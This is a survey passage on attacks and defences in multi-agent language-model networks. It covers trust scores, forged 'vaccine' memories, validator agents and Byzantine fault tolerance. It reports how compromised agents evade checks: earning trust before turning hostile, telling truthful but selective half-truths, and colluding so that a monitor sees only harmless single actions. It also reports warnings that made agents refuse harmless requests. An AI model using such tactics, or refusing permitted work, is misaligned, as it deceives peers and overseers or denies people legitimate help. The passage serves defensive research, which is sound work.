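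In networks of six agents, attacks succeeded on average 65% of the time when the attacker was the hub, 33% in a mesh and 24% when it was a leaf. This order matches the prediction, and Xie and colleagues likewise found higher infection rates when they planted a claim in a hub.

The agents' instructions also specified how agreeable they should be. When the hub was compromised, lowering agreeableness from high to medium cut the attack's success rate against GPT-OSS-120B on the commonsense questions from 99% to between 15% and 31%, depending on how persuasive the honest agents were. Against Ministral 3, the same change lowered the rate by only one point, from about 90%, evidently because that model does not follow such instructions reliably.

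Some of the detailed results contradict the theoretical model, in which a higher peer pull always increases the attacker's share. With GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini, highly agreeable agents resisted the attacker better than moderately agreeable ones in all sixteen comparisons where the attacker was in a mesh or on a leaf. This is probably because the highly agreeable agents followed the majority. A weighted average always gives a lone dissenter proportional influence, whereas an agent that goes along with four honest peers may disregard the fifth altogether. Agreeableness can therefore protect an agent as long as most of its peers are honest, so a leaf with a compromised hub cannot rely on it.

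### How far to trust the model

Fitted to all ten rounds, the model accounts for 85 to 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs, depending on the language model and the dataset. Fitted only to rounds 0 to 7, it still accounts for 77 to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. However, beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of little change after round 7 would also have done well. The agents' instructions may also have improved the fit, because they specified roughly how far to shift. Highly agreeable agents, for instance, were to move 70 to 80% of the way towards a peer that gave any reasoning.

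*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) sets a harder test for the Friedkin-Johnsen model by scoring how well it predicts the changes between rounds. The study ran 90 discussions of medical diagnoses, each with three agents and no attacker. The model explained 30 to 37% of the variation in the changes in the discussions used to fit it, but only 4 to 12% in other discussions. The agents' confidence in the right diagnosis also sometimes rose above the highest value any of them had started with. The model cannot reproduce such a rise because it takes weighted averages of the agents' opinions, whereas real agents can become more confident by finding new reasons for an answer.

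Pokharel and Dantu suggest that agents are pulled towards a hidden belief, or anchor, that differs from their first answer. A mathematical model with such an anchor explained 44% of the changes in unseen discussions for Llama 3.1 70B, but for gpt-oss-20b it did worse than always predicting the average change. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pull among 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding a pull towards one opinion shared by all agents running on the same LLM cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Starting opinions had almost no lasting influence. If this holds more widely, agents may be well anchored on subjects their training covered thoroughly, such as vaccine safety, but poorly anchored on recent details, such as the version number of a library released last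 week.

In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, a follow-up from the research group behind the original study, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) found that the fitted trust weights also change from question to question, and that agents gain influence mainly by being more confident than their peers. This improves the group's answer when the more confident agents are also more competent, but when the most confident agents are wrong, the group can do worse than a fixed average of the agents' first answers. An attacker can therefore gain influence by never expressing doubt.

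The model is good guidance for designers on which position is most dangerous and on the benefit of a lower weight in a mesh, but figures such as 54% depend on assumptions that real agents only roughly meet.

### A defence that adjusts trust

Abedini and colleagues' trust-adaptive defence is meant to reduce the attacker's influence without making agents wary of everyone. The network's owner tests the agents on questions with known answers, gives each one a trust weight between 0 and 1, and attaches that weight to its messages. The receiving agents have instructions to rank all agents by trust and follow the most trusted, even against a majority. The weight is text for the language model to take into account, and no software enforces it.

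The researchers tried three versions:

- **Warm-up:** The owner asks ten test questions beforehand and sets each weight to the agent's accuracy squared, so 80% accuracy gives a weight of 0.64. The weights then stay fixed.
- **Sparse updates:** Every weight starts at 0.5. The owner checks the agents' first answers on a random fifth of the real questions and adjusts the weights gradually.
- **Combined:** The weights start from the warm-up and then change through sparse updates.

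They tested the defence against a static attacker, which always gives wrong answers, and an adaptive attacker, which gains a high weight before turning hostile. The attack success rates below are averages over the three positions and both datasets.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
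| Static, sparse updates | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Static, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive, combined | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Against the static attacker, the warm-up at least halved the attack success rate for every model. Sparse updates lowered the rate for four models but raised it for MiniMax M2.5. The adaptive attacker reversed the benefit of the warm-up. With GPT-OSS-120B, the attack success rate rose to 95%, compared with 9% for the static attacker with no defence. The agents had been told to follow the peer with the highest trust weight instead of the majority, and that peer could now be the attacker. A network with wrong trust weights can therefore be much less safe than one with no trust weights.

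The combined version repaired much of this damage. Abedini and colleagues conclude that continued updates eventually catch such an attacker, but for three of the five models it still succeeded more often than the static attacker did without any defence. This is partly because the updates take time. Under the update rule, an agent that starts with full trust and gets every checked question wrong drops below a trust score of 0.5 after four checks and reaches zero after seven, or about 35 questions if one in five is checked.

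The averages also don't show whether the defence helps when the hub is compromised. It can't in the theory, because a leaf has no other peer to turn to. But it might in the experiment, where agents were instructed to include themselves in the ranking, so a leaf could prefer its own judgement to that of a hub it distrusted.

A more basic objection is that the defence needs an owner and suitable test questions. Abedini and colleagues set out to protect open networks, where agents belong to different parties and no central authority can impose rules, but their defence adds such an authority. They acknowledge this as a slight change to their assumptions. The owner also needs questions that resemble the real work and have known answers. Commonsense questions are easy to find, but if the web shop's owner already knew which version was safe, they would not need to ask the researcher. The owner could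 use older cases that have since been settled, but, as Abedini and colleagues point out, a good record on those does little to reveal an attacker that wants to influence one particular decision. Methods that estimate trust without known answers avoid some of these problems but have others.

### Warnings and vaccine memories

Developers can also make agents warier without scoring any agent. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to do this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. One was a warning in each agent's standing instructions. The other was a "vaccine", a forged memory in which the agent had received a suspicious request and handled it safely. In one such memory, the request was to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address.

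Both came in a passive form, which encouraged the agent only to be suspicious and refuse, and an active form, which also encouraged it to alert its colleagues. None of the texts mentioned the danger that the researchers later tested.

After the agents had begun normal work, the researchers sent one of them a harmful instruction that would wreck the laboratory if it reached the agent in charge of the robot and that agent carried it out. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of defence and model, using five OpenAI models. In a separate test, they gave agents with a realistic message history six unusual but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted. The averages over the five models were as follows:

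| Defence | Simulations without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The two warnings and the active vaccine each prevented about half of the harmful outcomes, and the differences among them are too small to rank them with this number of simulations. However, the warnings made agents refuse many more harmless requests, while the vaccines left acceptance unchanged. According to the paper's abstract, the defences tend to reduce collaboration, but in these figures only the warnings did. The difference was largest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, where both warnings and the passive vaccine prevented every harmful outcome. Acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive warning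 and to 17% with the active one, but stayed at 92% with the passive vaccine.

A vaccine may work better than a general warning because its forged memory gives the agent a specific example to compare messages with. A general warning leaves the agent to work out what counts as suspicious, and an agent in doubt may refuse anything odd.

The active forms may also help agents stop an attack that has already begun to spread. In one simulation, the first agent was compromised and passed the instruction on, but the vaccinated recipients refused it and warned the others, which ended the spread. In the spread model, such warnings could raise the recovery rate as well as lower the transmission probability. The effect was clearest in GPT-4o mini, the most vulnerable model, where the passive vaccine left the rate of safe simulations at 50% and the active one raised it to 86%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, however,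 the rate fell from 86% to 72% with the passive warning and to 67% with the active one.

The warnings probably reduced cooperation more in this test than they would in ordinary work. All six harmless requests concerned toxic substances or radiation, and one involved a study of how industrial solvents affect aquatic life. A cautious agent might well hesitate over such requests and still cooperate on everything else. Peigné and colleagues also note that accepting requests is only one part of collaboration. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and the attacks were simple, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

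The kind of attack tested also limits how far the result generalises. The harmful instructions were mostly urgent and dramatic, and agents learned from the forged memories to distrust such requests. The researcher's message recommending version 4.2 is neither urgent nor odd, so a coder vaccinated in this way would have no particular reason to doubt it.

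## Trust scores and the permissions they govern

A trust weight in the opinion model only sets how much a peer's view changes an agent's own. Developers can also use such a number to decide whether an agent accepts a message or whether the sender may use a tool. Developers who do this need to know what the number measures, because "trust" can mean several things.

### Identity, reliability and authority

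A valid signature establishes who sent a message (identity), but not how often the sender is right (reliability) or what the sender is allowed to make happen (authority).

Identity, reliability and authority can each exist without the other two. An agent that signs its messages but is usually wrong and holds no permissions has only an identity. A list of security holes in the project file is reliable if its entries have proved right whenever agents checked them, even though nobody knows who maintains it and it cannot trigger any action. A bearer token, a string of characters that lets anyone who presents it release the shop's program, provides only authority. The release software accepts it from a stranger with a bad record just as it does from the planner.

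Designers get into trouble when they let a trust score stand in for authority. Two proposals from October and September 2026 keep authority separate. *TrustJev* (2026) separates the policy that governs a model's decision from the untrusted evidence the model reads. On three benchmarks it beat five training-based alternatives in both useful decisions and resistance to attack, though its combined score was only about 0.6 to 1.1 points above the best competing method. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes a record for each delegated action. Different services add their own statements about authority, policy decisions and events to this record, and no service can overwrite another's statement.

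### The arithmetic of a good record

The usual way to score reliability is to count. In the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002, a peer's score is

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of its messages that turned out sound and unsound. The extra terms act like one good and one bad message that every peer starts with, so a newcomer scores 0.5. If every level of reliability was equally likely beforehand, the score is the peer's expected reliability given its record.

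Suppose the researcher has sent 20 good messages, which gives it a score of 21/22, or 0.95, and the coder accepts messages from any peer with a score of at least 0.8. An attacker then takes over the researcher, and every later message is bad. Even if the coder recognises each bad message as soon as it has acted on it, the score falls only to 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.81 after the first four, so the coder accepts a fifth. The fifth lowers the score to 0.78 and the coder refuses the sixth, but one bad message would have been enough to put the security hole into the payment program.

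A longer record makes this worse, because at this threshold the coder would accept roughly one bad message for every four good ones before it. After 200 good messages, it would accept fifty bad ones.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses two common remedies. One is a penalty that counts each bad message several times. If each counts three times, the researcher with 20 good messages gets two bad ones accepted instead of five. The other is a forgetting factor, which shrinks all past counts a little at every step so that older messages count for less. With the paper's factor of 0.985 and a threefold penalty, even a peer with an endless perfect record gets only six bad messages past a threshold of 0.8.

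The penalty also hurts honest peers. Nipu and colleagues show that the score of a peer with steady reliability *ρ* and penalty *ω* tends towards

*ρ* / (*ρ* + *ω*(1 − *ρ*))

A peer that is right 90% of the time ends up with a trust score of 0.75 under a threefold penalty, so a coder with a threshold of 0.8 would usually ignore it. To stay above 0.8 on average, the peer would have to be right more than 92% of the time.

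All of this assumes that someone can tell good messages from bad. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models made that judgement themselves. After each of several negotiations, they either reported feedback that went into the beta formula, scored their counterparts on five fixed measures, or judged them freely. The models identified a covert adversary within a few games. But a negotiator can observe how a counterpart behaved, whereas the coder may not learn for months that 4.2 was unsafe.

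### DynaTrust, Ev-Trust and credibility scoring

Three systems for language-model agents differ mainly in how they obtain that judgement. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) audits the instructions that agents send each other. A small language model screens every instruction and lets through those it classifies as clearly harmless. The rest go to a jury of agents with relevant expertise, whose votes are weighted by their trust scores and stated confidence. The verdict then changes the sender's score through a version of the beta formula with a heavy penalty.

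*Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is meant for open markets where agents buy services from each other. The buyer judges a seller by how closely its reply fits the request and how far the reply has drifted from the seller's earlier ones. Software measures both by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Bayes' rule then combines the two measurements to update the buyer's direct trust in the seller. The formulas imply that direct trust rises exactly when *k* times the fit exceeds *λ* times the drift, where *k* and *λ* are sensitivity settings. A reply that breaks a stated constraint, such as a required format, counts as having no fit and reduces direct trust to zero in one step.

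The third system starts from results. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, a team of agents answers a question, and a judge gives the answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1. The system also estimates each agent's contribution *c* to that answer, then updates the agent's credibility:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + *η c r*)

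where *η* sets the speed of learning. With *η* = 0.2, an agent with a credibility of 0.5 that contributed half of a completely wrong answer drops to 0.45. An honest agent whose correct answer the others overruled contributed little to the failure, so it loses little.

| | DynaTrust | Ev-Trust | Credibility scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Audit of each instruction | Fit with the request, drift from past replies | Quality of the team's answer, agent's contribution |
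| Starting trust | 1.0 | Reports from trusted neighbours | 0.5 |
| Update | Beta counts with a heavy penalty | Bayes' rule | Multiplication by 1 + *η c r* |
| Use of the score | Jury weight, isolation below 0.3 | Choice of partner and payment | Weight in the final answer |
| Measured effect | Blocked 92.4% of attacks, 2.2% false alarms | Eliminated malicious strategies and raised revenue in simulations | Usually raised accuracy with three of five agents hostile |

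The effects in the last row come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. DynaTrust has the most detailed results. Li and colleagues tested it by mixing ordinary programming tasks with harmful requests in four agent frameworks running on five language models. An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7% of the attacks. A rule that isolated an agent after a single failed check blocked 94.8%, slightly more than DynaTrust, but it flagged 15.3% of the harmless tasks and cut the share of tasks completed from 85.4% to 66.5%. DynaTrust kept that share at 84.9%.

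Most of DynaTrust's protection came from the audits. Averaged over the twenty combinations of framework and model, the system blocked about 80% of attacks without its trust record. Adding the record raised this by about 12 percentage points and cut false alarms by roughly two thirds, because a single odd message then had little effect. The attacks were built from openly harmful requests, which an auditor can recognise by their content. A recommendation of version 4.2 looks harmless, so the audit would probably pass it and the researcher's score would go up.

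Credibility scoring is better suited to handling wrong answers, but it depends on the quality of the judge. With GPT-4o mini as judge, it raised the accuracy of a team of Qwen2.5 agents on school mathematics from 65%, with a coordinator that received no scores, to 75.5%, though a simple majority vote did better on the same benchmark. With the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B as judge, the Qwen team's accuracy fell by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to prevent this might be more useful answering the questions itself.

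### Reading trust from a model's attention

A network can also score each message without using the sender's history. The simplest methods ask a language model for a rating or measure how improbable the text is in its context. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes A-Trust, which examines a model's internal computations as it processes the message. Language models contain many components called attention heads, each of which computes how strongly the model should draw on each earlier piece of text. A-Trust uses the pattern of these strengths as evidence of whether the message is trustworthy.

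It covers six dimensions of trust, which they derived from the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation:

- **Factual accuracy:** reliable evidence supports the message.
- **Logical consistency:** the message does not contradict itself.
- **Relevance:** it addresses the question or task.
- **Bias:** it is objective and free of prejudice.
- **Clarity:** it is unambiguous and concise.
- **Quality:** it is fluent and grammatical.

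He and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 messages, most of which violated exactly one dimension, and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B. For each message, they recorded each head's attention to it, averaged over the model's layers. They then trained a simple statistical classifier for each dimension to estimate the probability of a violation from these averages. The model used for scoring can be different from the receiving agent. In one test, the agents ran on GPT-4o while Llama 3.1 8B scored the messages, and the results were similar.

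The system discards a message if any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold. Factual accuracy has two thresholds. The system accepts a message below the lower one, rejects a message above the upper one, and has a second model check anything in between with a web search. The extra step is necessary because a single threshold for facts flagged 33% of messages that contained no factual violation, compared with 2 to 10% for the other dimensions.

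In networks of mostly four agents, A-Trust caught 77 to 90% of the malicious messages from four kinds of attack, while ratings by GPT-4o and the improbability measure caught between 43 and 68%. A-Trust also flagged about 7 to 10% of messages in ordinary runs. One attack rewrote an agent's role so that it introduced subtle errors. In a mesh working on physics questions, this attack raised the share of wrong answers from 39.6% to 68.3%. With A-Trust, the share was 42.6% without the attack and 47.9% with it, so the attack added about 5 points of error instead of 29. Across all tasks and layouts, A-Trust raised the error rate without an attack by 0.8 to 4.1 points.

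For the web shop, the result would depend almost entirely on the web search. The statement "Version 4.2 is the safe one" is clear, relevant, consistent and well written, and Llama 3.1 8B's training data cannot cover a library released after the model was trained. The model's attention pattern might show uncertainty, but only the release notes can confirm whether the statement is true.

### Newcomers, turned peers and selective peers

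A trust threshold can block a new agent that has no record as well as one that has a bad record. Under the beta formula with a threshold of 0.8, a new researcher starts at 0.5 and needs three good messages before the coder acts on what it sends. Someone must therefore check its messages while nobody is acting on them. DynaTrust avoids this problem by starting every agent at full trust, but an agent that is compromised from the start then also gets the highest score. Starting at full trust is sensible only where the owner vets new agents.

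In Ev-Trust, a buyer scores a newcomer from references by multiplying its trust in each trusted neighbour by that neighbour's trust in the newcomer, then averaging the products. If the coder trusts the planner at 0.9 and the reviewer at 0.8, and they trust the new researcher at 0.7 and 0.5 respectively, the researcher's indirect score is (0.63 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.52. References help most when the neighbours formed their opinions separately. If the reviewer only repeats the planner's view, the average counts the planner's experience twice.

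The worst case for any trust score built on history is an agent that becomes malicious after a long reliable record, like the attacker in Abedini and colleagues' experiments that first earned a high weight. Li and colleagues followed one such agent through 100 turns, during which it attacked 20 times. Its score fell with each attack and partly recovered in between, dropping below the isolation limit only at turn 69. The audits can still block individual messages until then, so the delay affects the agent's removal more than the filtering of its messages.

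He and colleagues tested a faster rule, which removes an agent when more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries violate a dimension of trust. The rule removed every compromised agent and no honest ones. However, the compromised agents must have attacked almost constantly to exceed the 80% threshold. If an agent with a clean record started attacking, the rule would remove it only after at least 17 flagged messages, assuming one message per query. He and colleagues argue that their system would expose an agent that behaves well at first, but they did not test such an agent.

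A peer that is truthful but selective is even harder for trust scores to handle. Suppose the researcher truthfully reports that version 4.2 is fast, widely used and compatible with the shop's program, but leaves out the security hole. Every statement counts as good, so after 20 such messages the beta score is 0.95. Under Ev-Trust, the reply would fit the request and resemble earlier ones. Of A-Trust's six dimensions, bias comes closest to the problem, but its training examples were about stereotypes, and none of the six covers missing information. Grice's original account did require speakers to give as much information as the exchange needs.

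Credibility scoring has an advantage here because it scores the result. The researcher loses credibility, even though it wrote nothing false, if the judge finds the hole in the finished program and traces it to the recommendation. But if the judge misses the hole, the scoring rewards the researcher for the omission.

### More trust, more exposure

Even an accurate score can lead an agent to hand over more than it should. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that higher trust between agents makes them both more successful and more exposed, which they call the trust-vulnerability paradox. They distinguish the strength of trust (how readily an agent accepts a peer's claims), its scope (what information and actions it authorises) and its revocability (how fast the permissions can be withdrawn).

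In their experiment, one agent held sensitive information and another asked for help with a task. A project manager planning a budget, for example, needs the team's total payroll but not a list of names and salaries. The researchers set the first agent's trust to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which it disclosed more than the task required. They ran 1,488 conversations in 19 scenarios. In the framework AgentScope, the rates were as follows:

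| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The framework mattered as well. With DeepSeek in AutoGen, the rate was already 38% at low trust and rose to 56%.

The experiment supports the exposure half of the paradox, but some increase in exposure was built in, because Xu and colleagues defined the trust setting partly as a looser limit on disclosure and a greater willingness to add detail. The evidence for the success half is much weaker. The success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its exposure rates, and they cite the same chart for both. They do not separately show that the agents completed more tasks. It is still plausible that more trusting agents would do so, since the warnings tested by Peigné and colleagues made agents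 refuse many harmless requests.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting the sensitive information among several agents, so that a requester needed pieces from more than one. At high trust, exposure fell from 71% to 38% with Llama-3-8B and from 50% to 39% with DeepSeek. At low trust, it rose from 5% to 15% with Llama-3-8B and from 12% to 21% with DeepSeek. They attribute the rise to the extra messages between agents, which count as slight exposure under their strict measure.

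### Permissions that shrink with trust

Splitting information limits what any one agent can give away, whatever its trust level. Trust-gated capability control, which Nipu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, adjusts what an agent can do as its trust score changes. A controller recalculates each agent's score at every step and issues short-lived permissions for actions such as using a tool or changing a file. An agent loses a permission when its score falls below that permission's threshold, which might be 0.3 for reading release notes and 0.8 for changing the payment program.

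The score combines five layers of trust: whether the agent's claims are right (epistemic), whether it behaves cooperatively, whether it keeps to its role, whether it is socially accountable, and whether it complies with institutional rules. Each layer has a beta score *Tₗ* with the penalty and forgetting factor described above. A weak layer also drags down the layers that depend on it. The effective trust of a layer is

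*Eₗ* = *Tₗ* ∏ₖ (1 − *cₗₖ*(1 − *Tₖ*))

where the product runs over the lower layers and *cₗₖ* is the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1. The controller then combines the five values into a composite score:

*Φ* = (*α*₁*E*₁ᵖ + … + *α*₅*E*₅ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The weights *α* add up to 1 and shift towards whichever layer has recently caused the most harm. The exponent *p* is negative, so the lowest values have the most influence on the composite. As *p* goes to minus infinity, the composite approaches the score of the weakest layer.

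Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on four layers but 0.125 on the epistemic one, because it is now wrong 70% of the time. The ordinary average of its scores is 0.745, enough to keep a permission with a threshold of 0.55. With equal weights, *p* = −6 and no dependence between layers, the composite is 0.16, so the agent loses the permission even if it appears cooperative.

Nipu and colleagues prove that the composite never exceeds the weakest layer's effective trust multiplied by *κ* = (smallest weight)^(1/*p*), which is about 1.31 in this example. A threshold of 0.55 therefore guarantees revocation once any layer's effective trust falls below about 0.42. If the smallest weight shrinks to 0.01, *κ* rises to 2.15 and revocation is guaranteed only below 0.26.

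After an agent's reliability drops, its score provably approaches the new level geometrically, which limits the delay before revocation. The rate depends on the forgetting factor. At a factor of 0.985, old evidence loses half its weight in about 46 steps. Yet in a simulation where the epistemic layer's reliability fell from about 90% to 30%, the controller revoked the permission after an average of 3.1 steps.

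The loss was probably this fast because the composite score was already close to the threshold. With the simulation's settings, the expected epistemic score falls only from about 0.75 to 0.68 in three steps and would take about eleven to fall below 0.55. But if the other layers depend fully on the epistemic one and the weights are equal, an honest agent with 90% reliability throughout has a composite of about 0.58. A few chance failures could then make it lose the permission too. The reported checks of the theory do not include how often honest agents lost permissions.

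The proofs rest on three stated assumptions: every layer has a check that is noisy but informative, the designer knows which layers depend on which, and the deployer has set suitable thresholds. They depend most on the first. The central theorem starts from an epistemic score that has already fallen, so it applies after the checks have detected the agent's errors. It offers no protection against an agent that is right 99 times and wrong once where it matters. The simulation tested the formulas on a single artificial agent with randomly generated successes and failures, and did not use a language model.

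The proposal also addresses a narrower problem than the one Xu and colleagues measured. Their agents disclosed too much to peers they had been set to trust, and those peers may have had no bad record for a controller to act on. The proposal doesn't remove the confused-deputy problem either, since the researcher can still induce the coder, which has a high score, to install version 4.2.

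## Checking by other agents: validators and votes

The coder cannot tell from a trust score whether a particular message is true, but another agent may be able to tell. A validator agent's task is to check other agents' messages or results, as the web shop's reviewer checks the coder's change.

Checking can also mean self-review, mutual critique or voting. In self-review, an agent rereads its own work, using the same model and usually the same context that produced the mistake. In mutual critique, agents comment on one another's work in addition to doing their own jobs. In a vote, several agents answer the same question and software counts the answers, which can filter out a mistake that no agent has spotted, as long as most of them did not make it. A validator, by contrast, only checks other agents' work, and its developer can give it rights that ordinary agents lack, such as blocking or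 rewriting a message.

### The Challenger and the Inspector

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of both mutual critique and a validator, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made agents faulty in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote an agent's standing instructions so that the agent kept doing its job but introduced errors that were hard to notice. In the second, software left the agent unchanged but altered its outgoing messages, by default changing a fifth of the lines in each one.

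The damage varied with the layout. Averaged over four kinds of task, one faulty agent lowered performance by 23.7 points in chains, 10.5 in networks where all agents talk to each other, and 5.5 in networks with a judge or leader above the workers. The last group probably lost the least because the judge usually saw several answers to the same question. The faulty agent was a worker, so this result is compatible with the finding of Xie and colleagues that a false claim is most dangerous at a hub. In one of the networks with a leader, a faulty solver lowered accuracy on arithmetic puzzles from 28% to 16%, and adding a faulty planner lowered it to 2%. The networks also used different prompts, so the layout may not explain the whole difference between them.

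Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. The Challenger, a form of mutual critique, is an instruction added to every agent's profile. Before starting its own work, the agent must judge whether the message it has just received comes from a malicious agent and answer "safe" or "unsafe". It does not rewrite the message. The Inspector, a validator, is an additional agent that intercepts every message. It sees the conversation history as well as the new message, and may rewrite any message it believes contains deliberate errors.

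The table shows the share of 164 short programming problems that a chain of analyst, coder and tester solved when the coder was faulty.

| Fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Altered messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Together, the remedies recovered 96.4% of the accuracy lost to rewritten instructions and 93.2% of that lost to altered messages. They had almost no downside when no agent was faulty. Huang and colleagues report that both remedies also helped in a network of two agents that take turns, but did not test either in a network with a leader.

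The chain lost over 30 points of accuracy even though it had a tester. Similarly, the networks tested by Xie and colleagues became infected despite their reviewers. The tester did help when the altered lines broke the rules of the programming language. Accuracy then fell by only 0.6 points, because this chain runs its code through ordinary software that rejects such lines. The tester mostly missed code that ran but gave the wrong result.

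There are two reasons to expect these remedies to work less well elsewhere. First, the test problems were short and self-contained, so an agent could check a solution by solving the problem again. An Inspector in the web shop could reread the whole conversation and still not know that version 4.2 has a security flaw. Second, the checkers were told in their prompts that a malicious agent was, or might be, taking part.

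Later results are weaker. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, used both remedies as baselines in five tests that tampered with agents' prompts, tools or memories. In one set of results, 14 to 46% of agents still behaved wrongly with the Challenger, compared with 12 to 27% with the Inspector, which did better in all five tests. In another set, the Challenger's figure ranged from 7 to 73%. The Challenger's results vary so much between attacks that it is hard to rely on without testing it on the network in question.

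### Who is responsible for the whole

Checking can fail even when no agent is compromised. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine honest agents running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

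The team's goals were for the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and for the average cost to stay below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching the required 27 brought the average to at least $1,445. The safety score, the share of sepsis cases caught, therefore measured which goal an agent or team favoured when it had to choose.

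Teams favoured safety less than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 with Claude Opus 4.6, and 1 and 5 with two weaker models. Stronger models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

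Srinivasan and colleagues first tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everyone. In each case, no coder could finish a part until its reviewer approved it. They repeated all three with reviewers told to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with the two newest models.

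Two other measures were more effective. In the first, the manager appointed a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. In the second, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and shared it with every coder. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
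|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Team with specification | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Team with lead and specification | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |

The lead alone matched a single agent on sepsis but barely helped on the recommender, and the specification alone helped modestly on both. Only the combination was fairly reliable, though Opus 4.6 still fell about 8 points short on the recommender. Because the goals conflict, a higher score also means a costlier sepsis program or a less popular news feed.

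The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. To test it, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Some saw the harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. The three behaviours the model recorded statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender, which could be chance. The study did not assign these behaviours at random, so even the larger figure doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

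It does suggest why the reviews failed. A reviewer who checks one part at a time can approve every part without anyone checking whether the whole is safe. The web shop's reviewer might confirm that version 4.2 runs and that the coder adapted the program correctly, assuming the researcher had checked security. Making the reviewer explicitly responsible for the payment program's security would remove that assumption. But the evidence comes only from teams of Claude models with no hostile members.

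Checks on individual actions are similarly weak against agents that work together. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agent networks, a language model monitored agents on a programming benchmark. It reduced the success rate of attacks by compromised agents by 60 percentage points, but made no difference when agents colluded, because their actions were harmless individually and did damage only in combination.

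### How many faulty agents a group can tolerate

A vote does not depend on any one checker noticing the fault. Computer scientists have worked out how many faulty members a group can have and still agree. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Like a traitor, a component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different messages to different peers.

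In the basic version, one member sends an order to all the others. A solution must meet two conditions:

1. All honest recipients act on the same order.
2. If the sender is honest, they act on the order it sent.

Lamport and colleagues proved that this is possible with ordinary messages only if the total number of members *n* is more than three times the number of faulty ones *m*:

*n* > 3*m*

Seven agents can therefore tolerate two faulty ones, because seven is more than three times two, but tolerating three would take at least ten agents.

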